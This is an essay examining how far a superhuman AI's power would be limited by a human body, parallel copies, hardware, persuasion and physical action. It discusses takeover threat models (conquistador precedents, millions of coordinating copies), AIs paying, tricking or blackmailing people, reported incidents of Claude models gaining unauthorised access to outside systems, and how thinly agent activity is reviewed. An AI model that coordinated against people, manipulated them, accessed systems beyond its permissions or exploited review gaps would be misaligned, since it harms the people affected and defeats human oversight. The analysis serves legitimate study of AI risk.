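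People seem to be slow at deliberate tasks because their thinking is slow. Elon Musk has said he started the brain-implant company Neuralink partly because fingers are too slow to communicate with a computer. Zheng and Meister predict that even with an implant, his brain would communicate at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead. Jiang is more cautious because all these measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out faster thinking that never shows in behavior.

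If Zheng and Meister are right, a faster mind could push the human body beyond the measured rates. Based on Angle's figure, a body under full conscious control might express dozens of times as much as people do, but only a machine could keep up with it, and a human listener would still need ordinary speech. The eyes have even more unused capacity, since the optic nerve can carry up to about 100 million bits per second. But they see sharply only near the centre of the visual field and usually move three or four times a second, so reading could not speed up by nearly as large a factor.

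*Living Together* (2017) compares how much a system computes with how much it can communicate. The ratio is about 10 for a computer and about 10¹⁶ for a person, based on a rough guess about the brain's computing power. A superhuman mind in a human body would have an even higher ratio, so it could communicate only a tiny fraction of its thinking, though that fraction might still be very valuable.

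### Sleep, lifespan and being in one place

A human body sleeps for about a third of its life and has perhaps 40 to 50 working years. A mind that ran on brain tissue would presumably sleep too, but one that only controlled the body could keep thinking all night. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a person, eight hours of sleep would give it almost a year of uninterrupted thought, though it would learn nothing new from the world until the body woke.

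The body can also be in only one place and hold one conversation at a time. In ten hours of 20-minute meetings, it could speak to 30 people a day. People follow only one train of thought at a time, and Markus Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery". He and Zheng speculate that brains first evolved to steer animals towards food, and an animal can take only one path at a time. A superhuman mind might follow a thousand trains of thought, but with one body it could talk about them only one by one.

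### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a computer's work faster has a limited effect on the whole. The law that bears his name applies to any job with a fixed series of steps. Let *p* be the share of the time that goes on thinking and *s* the factor by which thinking speeds up. If the job used to take 1 unit of time, it now takes 1 − *p* for everything else and *p*/*s* for the thinking:

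overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times faster | Thought 1,000 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster in a virtual environment. He guesses they might make progress 50 times faster. With *s* = 1,000 and a speed-up of 50, the formula gives *p* ≈ 0.98, which leaves about nine minutes of an eight-hour day for everything except thinking.

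This is plausible only because his researchers have no physical bodies. They could presumably talk and write to one another as fast as they think, and would wait mainly for their computers. A researcher in a human body would easily spend nine minutes on email alone. If reading, typing, meetings and waiting took up four hours of an eight-hour day, *p* would be 0.5, and even infinitely fast thought would only double the rate of progress.

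Yudkowsky also guesses that computers a thousand times faster would speed up research at most fivefold. A speedup close to fivefold would mean that researchers spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for computers, which can't be right if they spend 98 per cent of it thinking. His guesses are easier to reconcile if researchers change how they work, and he expects the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, for example. Amdahl's law assumes the steps stay the same, so it can understate the gain for anyone clever enough to change them.

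It also covers only speed, whereas a better mind can reduce the amount of physical work needed. If a biologist spends half her time thinking and half running experiments, infinitely fast thought would only double her productivity. If she also chose her experiments so well that she needed only a tenth of them, she would finish in a twentieth of the original time.

Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, considers an agent that speeds up while its surroundings stay the same. The world appears slower to the agent, which receives less new information for each hour of thought. The agent can reflect more on what it has seen and should make better decisions, but Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can get out of a fixed amount of information.

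### Where a short answer is enough

A superhuman program has acted through a human body. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in Seoul, one of its developers, Aja Huang, sat at the board and placed its stones. A Go board has 361 points, so specifying a move takes at most 8.5 bits, and specifying a hundred moves takes about 850 bits. A good typist could enter that much information in a minute and a half. Relying on human hands did not limit AlphaGo to human-level play, because nearly all the value lay in choosing the moves.

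Proofs are similar. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem that had been open for more than 350 years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 14,000 hours. The two papers that completed the proof come to about 130 pages, which would take about 17 hours to type at 400 words a page and the average typing speed. Suppose he also had to read a million words of other people's mathematics, which would take another 70 hours at the average reading speed. If we simplify by counting the rest of his work as thinking, a mind that could do the same thinking instantly would need about 87 hours, or just over two working weeks. That is about 160 times faster than Wiles.

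A short message can carry this much value because its readers already know so much. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index in a codebook that speaker and listener share, so that saying "car" saves a long description. A mathematician can likewise name a theorem without repeating its proof. But an idea far ahead of its audience might need a lot of explanation. Yudkowsky points out that someone in 1517 who saw the design of a modern air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. An inventor stuck in 1517 would have to teach the physics and find someone able to make the parts.

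### Where the hands or the clock set the pace

Surgery depends far more on the body. Suppose an operation takes four hours and the surgeon spends a tenth of that time pausing to decide what to do. With instant thought, the operation would still take 3 hours and 36 minutes, so the surgeon would be only 1.1 times as fast. A superhuman surgeon might make fewer mistakes and save patients whom nobody else could. But even a perfect surgeon who did two operations a day, 200 days a year, would treat only 400 people a year.

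The same surgeon could do more good by writing. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate among surgery patients at eight hospitals fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when staff began using a 19-item checklist. A person can type such a list in a few minutes. But when David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 Ontario hospitals that had introduced checklists, they found no significant drop in deaths. The benefit of a good idea can depend heavily on what other people do with it.

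Waiting is even harder to avoid. Concrete usually takes about four weeks to reach its rated strength, a mouse is pregnant for about three, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. A superhuman scientist could plan the next trial in the meantime or look for an earlier sign that the treatment works. But a scientist with a thousand bodies would face the same delays, so they don't come from having a human body.

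### Acting through other people

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked how Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, would get a cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and try to persuade it, but if the cat refused, his intelligence would not help. Cegłowski anticipated the complaint that Hawking's disability made the example unfair, and replied that an AI on a server would have no body and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people.

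Maciej Cegłowski argues that Stephen Hawking's intelligence would not have helped him get an unwilling cat into a carrier, but Hawking would have asked someone else to do it. His career is good evidence that a mind can do a lot even when it communicates very slowly. After he lost his voice in 1985, he communicated through a computer at no more than about 15 words per minute, and in his last years at only one or two. He still finished *A Brief History of Time*, which sold more than 10 million copies, and went on publishing physics. But he relied on students, nurses and engineers who wanted to help him, and he had done his most famous work before he lost his voice. Cegłowski's point still holds when others have no reason to cooperate.

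The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the opposite side in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), arguing that a small group with modest advantages in technology, experience and cunning can sometimes overpower a much larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. Between 1507 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque took Hormuz, Goa and Malacca, three of the main ports of the Indian Ocean, with forces that rarely exceeded 2,000. These invaders were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, so Kokotajlo thinks an AI with larger advantages might do the same.

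Historians give the conquerors much less credit. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasises disease and divisions among the native peoples. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital before the final siege, and most of the besieging army were Tlaxcalans and other local peoples with their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs. An epidemic had probably also killed the previous Inca emperor and set off a civil war before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo fairly replies that Afonso had no such help from disease, but Afonso also had local allies, a navy and a kingdom behind him.

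The famous attempts at conquest are the successful ones, so an estimate of the odds based on Cortés and Pizarro alone will be far too high. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with much the same weapons and experience as Cortés, and four of them survived.

Still, Cortés had only one body. He spoke to the peoples of Mexico through interpreters, chiefly an enslaved woman named Malintzin, so his words often reached them more slowly than normal speech. One person can have large effects despite such physical limits when thousands of others carry out the plan. A superhuman mind in a human body would need their cooperation too. It might persuade people better than anyone else, but it could speak privately with only a few dozen a day. To reach millions, it would have to write or broadcast, as politicians and authors already do.

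### Yudkowsky's list

Yudkowsky didn't say in his rhetorical questions to Chollet how an AI with only one body would do the things he described. Some of his examples are much more plausible than others under that limit.

**Absorbing the internet.** Llama 3's training text came to roughly 11 trillion words. Reading it without a break would take about 88,000 years at the average human speed, and nearly 900 years at a hundred times that speed. Even the most extreme human readers get through far less. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) mentions the British prime minister William Gladstone, who claimed to have read 22,000 books. At 80,000 words each, those books would total less than 2 billion words, and reading them would have taken him more than five hours a day for 60 years.

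A superhuman mind could not absorb the internet through human eyes, but it might not need to. It could search for what it wanted and read only that, and it would probably choose what to read better than a person would. It might also start with the internet's contents in its memory, as language models do. Chollet's thought experiment doesn't settle whether the brain starts with knowledge or must acquire it all through the body.

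**Taking over the stock market.** Placing an order by hand takes a few seconds, which is fast enough for a patient investor. The fastest traders compete over millionths of a second, but a person can write a program to trade at that speed. The larger obstacle is money. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the best-known fund of the mathematician Jim Simons averaged 66 per cent a year before fees over three decades. Someone who started with $10,000 and did equally well would reach $10 billion in about 27 years. Simons's fund paid out its profits to stay at around that size, because larger trades would have moved prices against it.

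A superhuman investor might grow rich faster, especially if other people gave it their savings to invest. But it would soon run into the same difficulty with large trades. World stock markets are worth more than $100 trillion, so it could probably become one of the richest people alive while owning only a small share of the market. An investor without a body would face the same limits.

In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. A mind in a human body could have written a program like it, since the code is short enough to type. Yudkowsky's next step, building new biology, would still be possible but slower, because it takes laboratory work, and much of that work is waiting.

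To a mind that thought a million times faster than a human, a minute would feel like almost two years. Saying a 15-word sentence would feel like about two months, and waiting for the answer could feel just as long. Most of the extra speed would have little practical effect. If a job is 99 per cent thinking and the rest still happens at human speed, thinking a thousand times faster gets the whole job done 91 times faster, while thinking a million times faster gets it done just under 100 times faster.

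Such a mind might be able to get around some of these limits by typing software to do what it couldn't do with its own hands. A program of 100,000 words takes about 32 hours to type at average speed, and computers could then run it day and night. Typing out a copy of itself would take far longer. If the mind consisted of a trillion 16-bit numbers, this would take about 50,000 years at 10 bits per second.

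### Faster, better or slightly above human

If "superhuman" means only faster, how much the mind achieves depends on how much of its work is thinking. Yudkowsky's factor of 50 would be generous for most jobs done through a body, but at that speed a 40-year career would contain 2,000 years of ordinary research, which is what a team of 50 might produce in the same time if its members never had to explain anything to one another. That is far more than one smart person achieves, but far less than the world's scientists achieve together. In surgery or building work, the same mind would be barely ahead of its colleagues. Speed also doesn't guarantee better ideas. An average chess player who thought a thousand times faster would look further ahead, but might still judge the positions poorly.

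Chollet's claim fails most clearly for a mind that is much better than ours. In any task where a short answer carries most of the value, human hands can deliver an answer that no human could have found, as Huang's did in Seoul. The task then limits how good the answer can be. Hutter notes that nobody can play noughts and crosses better than perfectly, and that chess also has a best possible strategy, although no computer can work it out. In science and engineering, people are probably far from the best possible answers, so a superhuman mind should be able to do much better. The body would still limit how many answers the mind could deliver and how many experiments it could run by hand. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to treat something as harmless because it has a limit, and gives the example of a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

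Chollet is roughly right about a mind only slightly above human level, as the record of gifted people suggests. Such a mind would have the same kind of body as its colleagues and would read, type and sleep as they do, so its only advantage would be somewhat better judgement. Even if it were the best in several fields at once, it would have to choose which one to spend its time on.

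## Which of these limits does an AI outside a human body escape?

Chollet's thought experiment gives the AI a single human body, but real AI systems run on computers in data centres, where their developers can copy them, restart them and give them more hardware. Many of the delays a superhuman mind would face in a human body come from having one pair of eyes, one pair of hands and one voice, so an AI without a body should avoid those delays.

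In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) surveyed the ways a mind running on a computer could outdo a human one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up a similar list in *Superintelligence* (2014). Both wrote before large language models existed, so their lists can be read as predictions. Most of the advantages they named now exist in some form, though often a weaker one than they imagined.

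### Running many copies

Copying a digital mind takes as long as copying a large file, and the only cost is the hardware to run the copy. The number of copies therefore depends on the available computing power.

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay from 2022, Holden Karnofsky estimated that number for the first AI able to do any job that a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes vastly more computation than running it. If the same computers then ran copies for a year,

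number of copies = training computation / (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He concluded that AIs no cleverer than people could overpower humanity through their numbers if they coordinated against it.

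Nobody knew in 2022 how much computation each copy would need. If each needed ten times more than the estimate assumes, there would be a tenth as many copies. A developer who rents its computers would have to pay for that year of computing on top of the cost of training. Sotala, who made different assumptions, calculated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself if it hijacked as many home computers as the most successful criminals do.

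### Speed and memory

Bostrom points out that nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor goes through about 2 billion cycles. Optical fibre carries signals at about 200 million metres per second, while Bostrom gives a figure of 120 metres per second for the fastest nerves. Signal speed also limits how large a mind can be. If a signal has to cross the mind and return within a hundredth of a second, a brain can't be more than about 60 centimetres across, but a computer could be 1,000 kilometres across.

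These ratios don't measure how fast a machine thinks, because a language model performs billions or even trillions of operations to produce each word. Current models typically write a few dozen words per second, perhaps ten to twenty times as fast as people talk. That is a large advantage, though far short of the million-fold speed-up in Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet. Even small advantages add up, and Sotala notes that a mind only 10 per cent faster than a person gains more than a month each year.

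Sotala also noted that computers were improving mainly by doing more things at once, which helps little when each step of a task depends on the one before. The extra power might instead let a mind follow more trains of thought or consider more factors in a decision. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that people who get more processors often use them to solve a larger problem in the same time rather than to finish the same problem sooner.

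Memory is another limit that an AI only partly escapes. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold a lot of knowledge, but the model can't always reproduce it accurately and may misquote a book from its training data. Its exact memory is the text it is currently processing and any files it can open. Many current models can process about a million tokens at once, the length of several long novels, though they tend to miss more details as the text gets longer. People keep exact records too, but have to read them at about 238 words per minute.

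### Sharing what one copy learns

The biggest difference between digital and biological minds, according to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, may be how they pass on knowledge. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, explains that thousands of identical copies can study different data and then pool what they have learned. Suppose *n* copies begin with the same weights, *w*. Copy 1 learns from its data by making a change *d*₁ to its weights, copy 2 makes a change *d*₂, and so on. Every copy then adopts the weights

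*w* + (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*

Copies of an AI model can exchange weights, which gives every copy some of what each one learned, although none has seen all the data. For a model with a trillion weights, each exchange involves a trillion numbers. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections. They have to describe what they know and let others imitate them, and a lecture conveys very little information by comparison.

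Hinton adds that averaging works only if every copy runs exactly the same program, which requires precisely made chips that use a lot of energy. Computers could use much less energy by exploiting the quirks of their particular hardware, as brains do, but then each machine's knowledge would be useless to the others and would be lost when the machine broke.

Developers use this kind of averaging to train large models, but the weights usually stay fixed after release. If one copy then finds a fix for a customer's software, the other copies can't use it unless someone stores it where they can read it or uses it to train a new version. Copies at work therefore use written messages and files to share most of what they discover, much as people do, though they read and write faster.

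### Tools, rest and larger computers

An AI can send commands to other software and read the results without a screen or keyboard. Sotala discusses a further step that Yudkowsky proposed, a "codic cortex" that would perceive code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. People see that a blue object is blue in both yellow and red light, and a mind with such a cortex might see just as easily that two very different-looking programs do the same thing.

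A digital mind also needs no sleep. Sotala describes the researcher Carl Shulman's idea of saving a copy of a mind while it is rested and returning to that copy whenever it tires. Language models don't tire, but their work can deteriorate during a long session as old text accumulates. Developers handle this similarly, by starting a new session with a short summary. Models don't age either, because anyone who has the weights can run them on new machines. But their knowledge goes out of date, and companies retire them when better models arrive.

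The skull limits the size of a human brain, but an AI outside a body can use as many computers as a company can get. The company can use them to run more copies of the AI, let each copy work longer on a problem, or train a larger model. But more hardware doesn't automatically improve an existing model's judgement, and training a new model takes months.

### Moving Bun to a new language

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Anthropic's model Claude rewrote Bun, a program that runs and builds JavaScript software, in 11 days in May 2026. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, supervised them as they moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in managing memory, which Zig leaves to programmers, and Rust rules out many such mistakes. Sumner thinks three engineers who already knew the program would have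 needed about a year.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude preparing a guide to the translation, then set up about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days. At the busiest times, four ran at once with 16 copies of Claude in each. In a typical workflow, one copy translated a file, two searched the result for mistakes and another corrected them. The reviewers saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, because Sumner had found that a copy tended to approve its own work.

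The copies worked through the night, making 306 sets of changes between 2 and 3 a.m. one morning. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines per minute. The finished change added just over a million lines. At five words a line, one person typing at average speed would need about 1,600 hours to enter that much, or most of a working year. A superhuman mind in a human body might write a translation program instead, though.

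Two minutes into the first full run, the copies began to disrupt one another because they were working in the same folder. One set aside unfinished changes while another brought changes back and discarded work. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the work among four folders, since the machine didn't have enough disk space to give every copy its own. The machine still ran out of space later, and it crashed several times during testing.

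The new version eventually passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the change introduced, all since fixed. He also says Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the new version since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own installation of Claude Code, which contained a newer version of Bun than any official release.

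Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. The one-year estimate is his guess. The job also suited AI unusually well, because the old program specified what the new one should do and tests could check the result automatically. Even so, one engineer and many copies of the model did in 11 days what no single person could have done by hand in that time, and this did not require a mind much better than a good programmer's.

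### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic as a whole runs far more copies than Sumner used. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. METR reported that month that about 1,200 agents had messaged one another during a test.

Thirty thousand agents are not equivalent to 30,000 researchers. Anthropic said Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Supervision also has to cover a huge amount of activity. Automated systems flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week for further checks, and people looked at only about 50 of the most serious cases.

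Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR's Kwa (2026), writing in a personal capacity, points out that research isn't eight times faster as a result, because programming is only part of the job. He calculates that each researcher's output has more than doubled if a line of code is worth as much as before, though some of his colleagues disagree. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, considered its research significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast. Kwa and Anthropic could both be right if the new code is wordier or less useful, or if researchers spend more time waiting for computers.

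The delays seem to have moved to other parts of the work, as Amdahl's law predicts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic could no longer review code as fast as Claude wrote it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the tasks hardest to automate would take up more of its researchers' effort and hold back progress, and that computing power was another constraint. This supports Chollet's emphasis on bottlenecks, but a company can already be producing far more than one smart person could when it reaches them.

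### Kasparov against the World

Escaping a single body helps most if many copies together can do much more than one. The internet chess match that Yudkowsky cites in MIRI's reply to Chollet is a useful test of whether many minds can outperform one. Garry Kasparov played White against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who had a day to vote on each move. The game lasted four months and 62 moves.

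The crowd of fifty thousand lost, but it played far better than most of its members could have alone, mainly because a few of them organised the best ideas. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Much of the credit belongs to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old master and one of the four official advisers, who proposed a new idea on the tenth move and drew together other strong players' analysis. Near the end, her advice on one move appeared too late for the vote, and the crowd chose a worse move.

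In principle, digital minds could exchange far more information than the crowd could through speech and writing. But today's agents mostly communicate in text, so they have to summarise what they know and may leave out what another copy needs.

Sotala also suggests that copies of an AI might share one goal and cooperate perfectly, whereas people in a group often leave the work to others because each has their own interests. But a shared goal isn't enough. In the Bun project, Sumner's copies all had the same task and still discarded one another's work because none of them knew what the others were doing.

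### Copies make the same mistakes

The chess model trained on beginners' games outplayed them because their mistakes differed. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their answers helps less. Suppose each copy estimates some quantity, its error has variance *v* (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and the errors of any two copies have correlation *r*. If we average the estimates of *n* copies, the variance of the remaining error is

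*v* × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and a thousand copies reduce the variance to a thousandth. If *r* is 0.2, a thousand copies are only about as good as five independent minds. If *r* is 0.5, any number of copies is at best as good as two independent minds.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Copies of a single model probably do so more often. Developers can reduce the problem by giving copies different information and instructions, as Sumner did with his reviewers, or by checking their answers against something outside the model. Bun's tests would have caught a mistake even if all 64 copies had missed it.

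### Experiments with more agents

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team of agents did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its own test of online research. One agent planned the search and assigned parts of it to others, which worked in parallel. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a related test Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained most of the differences in performance. So part of the benefit of more agents may come simply from using more computation.

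*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into separate parts, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. The teams used up effort on messages and lost track of the plan.

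Large programming projects have had similar trouble. When the software company Cursor let 20 agents coordinate as equals, they spent so long waiting for one another that they did only as much work as two or three. Cursor did better after it made some agents planners and others workers. In early 2026 Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. When the copies tried to compile Linux, a huge operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. The extra copies became useful again once an existing compiler handled most of the files, which let each copy work on different ones.

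In an AI safety experiment, Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude to find better ways of training a strong model with the help of a weaker one. The Next Web reports that the copies shared their findings and closed 97 per cent of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent. According to Winsome Marketing, Anthropic warned that the methods did not transfer cleanly to its full-scale models. The experiment compared the nine copies with people rather than with a single copy, so it doesn't show how much worse one copy would have done.

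More copies of an AI clearly help when a job divides into parts that someone can check separately. They help much less, and can do harm, when the steps must happen in sequence or the job depends on one good idea. In those cases, making the AI more intelligent helps more than adding copies.

People can also form teams. Sotala considers an argument by James Bach that companies and governments are already more powerful than any individual, so AI would only add to the power they already have. He replies that an organisation can hire more people but can't make them think faster, and it tends to lose efficiency as it grows. An organisation of AI agents can add more agents and may also be able to improve how they think, though the experiments suggest that it too loses efficiency as the number of agents rises.

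### Chips, electricity and money

An AI without a human body still needs hardware and electricity. The largest AI data centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about 50 million human brains at 20 watts each. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* reports that AI servers used enough electricity in 2024 to power more than 7.2 million homes. If these are typical American homes, that is nearly 9 gigawatts, enough for more than 400 million brains.

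A data centre also serves many people at once, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between one AI and one person. Suppose a server with eight AI chips draws 10 kilowatts and handles 100 requests at a time. Each request then takes 100 watts, as much as five brains. An AI can be less efficient than a brain because it doesn't have to find its own energy or carry its own cooling.

What the hardware does restrict is how many of the advantages an AI can have at once:

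number of copies × computation per second for each copy ≤ total computation per second

A developer who wants each copy of an AI to think ten times as much per second can run only a tenth as many copies on the same machines. A larger model needs more computation for every word, so fewer copies of it can run too. Calculations that assume millions of copies, much higher speed and a much larger model may therefore count the same chips several times.

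Cost is another limit. At Anthropic's list prices, the Bun project would have cost about $165,000. That is about $10 an hour per copy if all 64 ran throughout, but they didn't, so the true figure was probably higher. This is still much cheaper than a software engineer. Running 30,000 agents nonstop at $10 an hour, however, would cost $2.6 billion a year (Anthropic doesn't pay list prices, and its agents may do lighter work). Drawing on the economist Robin Hanson, Sotala argues that owners will keep making copies as long as another one earns more than it costs to run.

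These limits can change quickly. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Few problems have had speedups that large, but a more efficient program can let an AI run more copies of itself on the same chips. Building more hardware is slower. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, a new chip factory takes several years, and both depend on power companies and suppliers.

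### Removed, replaced and unchanged

| Limit on a mind in a human body | Without the body | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and typing speed | Removed when dealing with software | People still read and answer at human speed |
| Sleep and ageing | Removed | Hardware fails, and knowledge goes out of date |
| Being in one place at a time | Replaced | The number of copies the hardware can run |
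| Size and energy supply of the brain | Replaced | Chips, electricity and money |
| Slow learning from others | Partly removed | Weights are usually fixed after training, so copies share notes |
| Difficulty of working in a group | Replaced | Shared mistakes, duplicated work and the need for checks |
| Steps that must happen in order | Unchanged | A faster mind can shorten only the thinking |
| Waiting for experiments and for other people's consent | Unchanged | The same delays for any researcher |

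The limits that replace the body's still matter, but they are easier to push back. A company with enough money can double its number of chips and wait for better ones, while nobody can give a brain a second pair of eyes or add a litre to a skull. Chollet's comparison with a smart person omits this difference because the AI in his thought experiment has a body that no amount of investment can enlarge.

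## How can an AI without a body act on the physical world, and what still holds it back?

A human body slows a mind down but gives it hands, which an AI on a server lacks. Yampolskiy (2021) argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* that anything with internet access can still hire people, spend digital money and reach devices and infrastructure. He is briefly answering the claim, made by some people, that an AI without a body could never hurt anyone, one of dozens of objections to worrying about AI that he lists.

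Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, give a longer answer in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could pay, trick or blackmail people, or simply ask for their help. It could also control robots and do anything that a remote worker or a hacker can do. They compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also note that many users demanded GPT-4o back when OpenAI withdrew it, although the model had only flattered them and had not tried to win supporters.

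These answers refute the claim that harm requires a body, but they don't show how much an AI could get done. A crime boss in prison usually relies on an organisation he built while he was free, whose members know him and may fear him. An AI would have to find or create its helpers, and the evidence on how well it could do so differs greatly between computers, people and robots.

### Machines that already take orders from computers

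In May 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the East Coast of the United States. The company shut the pipeline down for about five days, and many petrol stations ran dry. The attackers needed only computers to cause this disruption. Anthropic has described four incidents in which its Claude AI models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

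However, a connected machine can do only what its makers built it to do. A hacker can stop the fuel in a pipeline but can't use the pipeline to build another one. An AI that acts only through existing equipment can therefore disrupt things much more easily than it can make new ones, which would require people or robots.

### Persuading people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most cases, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

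| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual tested in these rounds had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

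The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and delayed each reply by about 92 seconds, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

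This comes close to testing Chollet's thought experiment. An AI that had to communicate at the pace of a human body performed like a very good human. The result is evidence for his view, but it covers only models from 2025 and early 2026 that the researchers had told to persuade by giving information. A much better mind might find the one argument that would change a particular person's mind and fit it in 54 words. A human body talking at 150 words per minute could also deliver one of the AI's long replies in about two minutes.

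In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect of the AI or the humans on donations.

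Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A gift of a few pence to a respected charity hardly tests that prediction, because people have much stronger reasons to refuse an AI that asks them to break the law or hand over their savings. The participants were also paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas most people can end a chat whenever they like. But an AI that can talk to millions of people needs to persuade only a few of them.

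### Working through other people's hands

AI systems have already organised people on a small scale. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a storytelling event that language models planned and invited people to attend, and a Halloween parade that drew a crowd after a language model helped to advertise it, though no parade existed. In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office while people stocked the shelves. These helpers did the physical work without difficulty, so Claude's lack of a body did not hold it back. The shop lost money mainly because Claude sold things too cheaply and gave discounts to anyone who asked.

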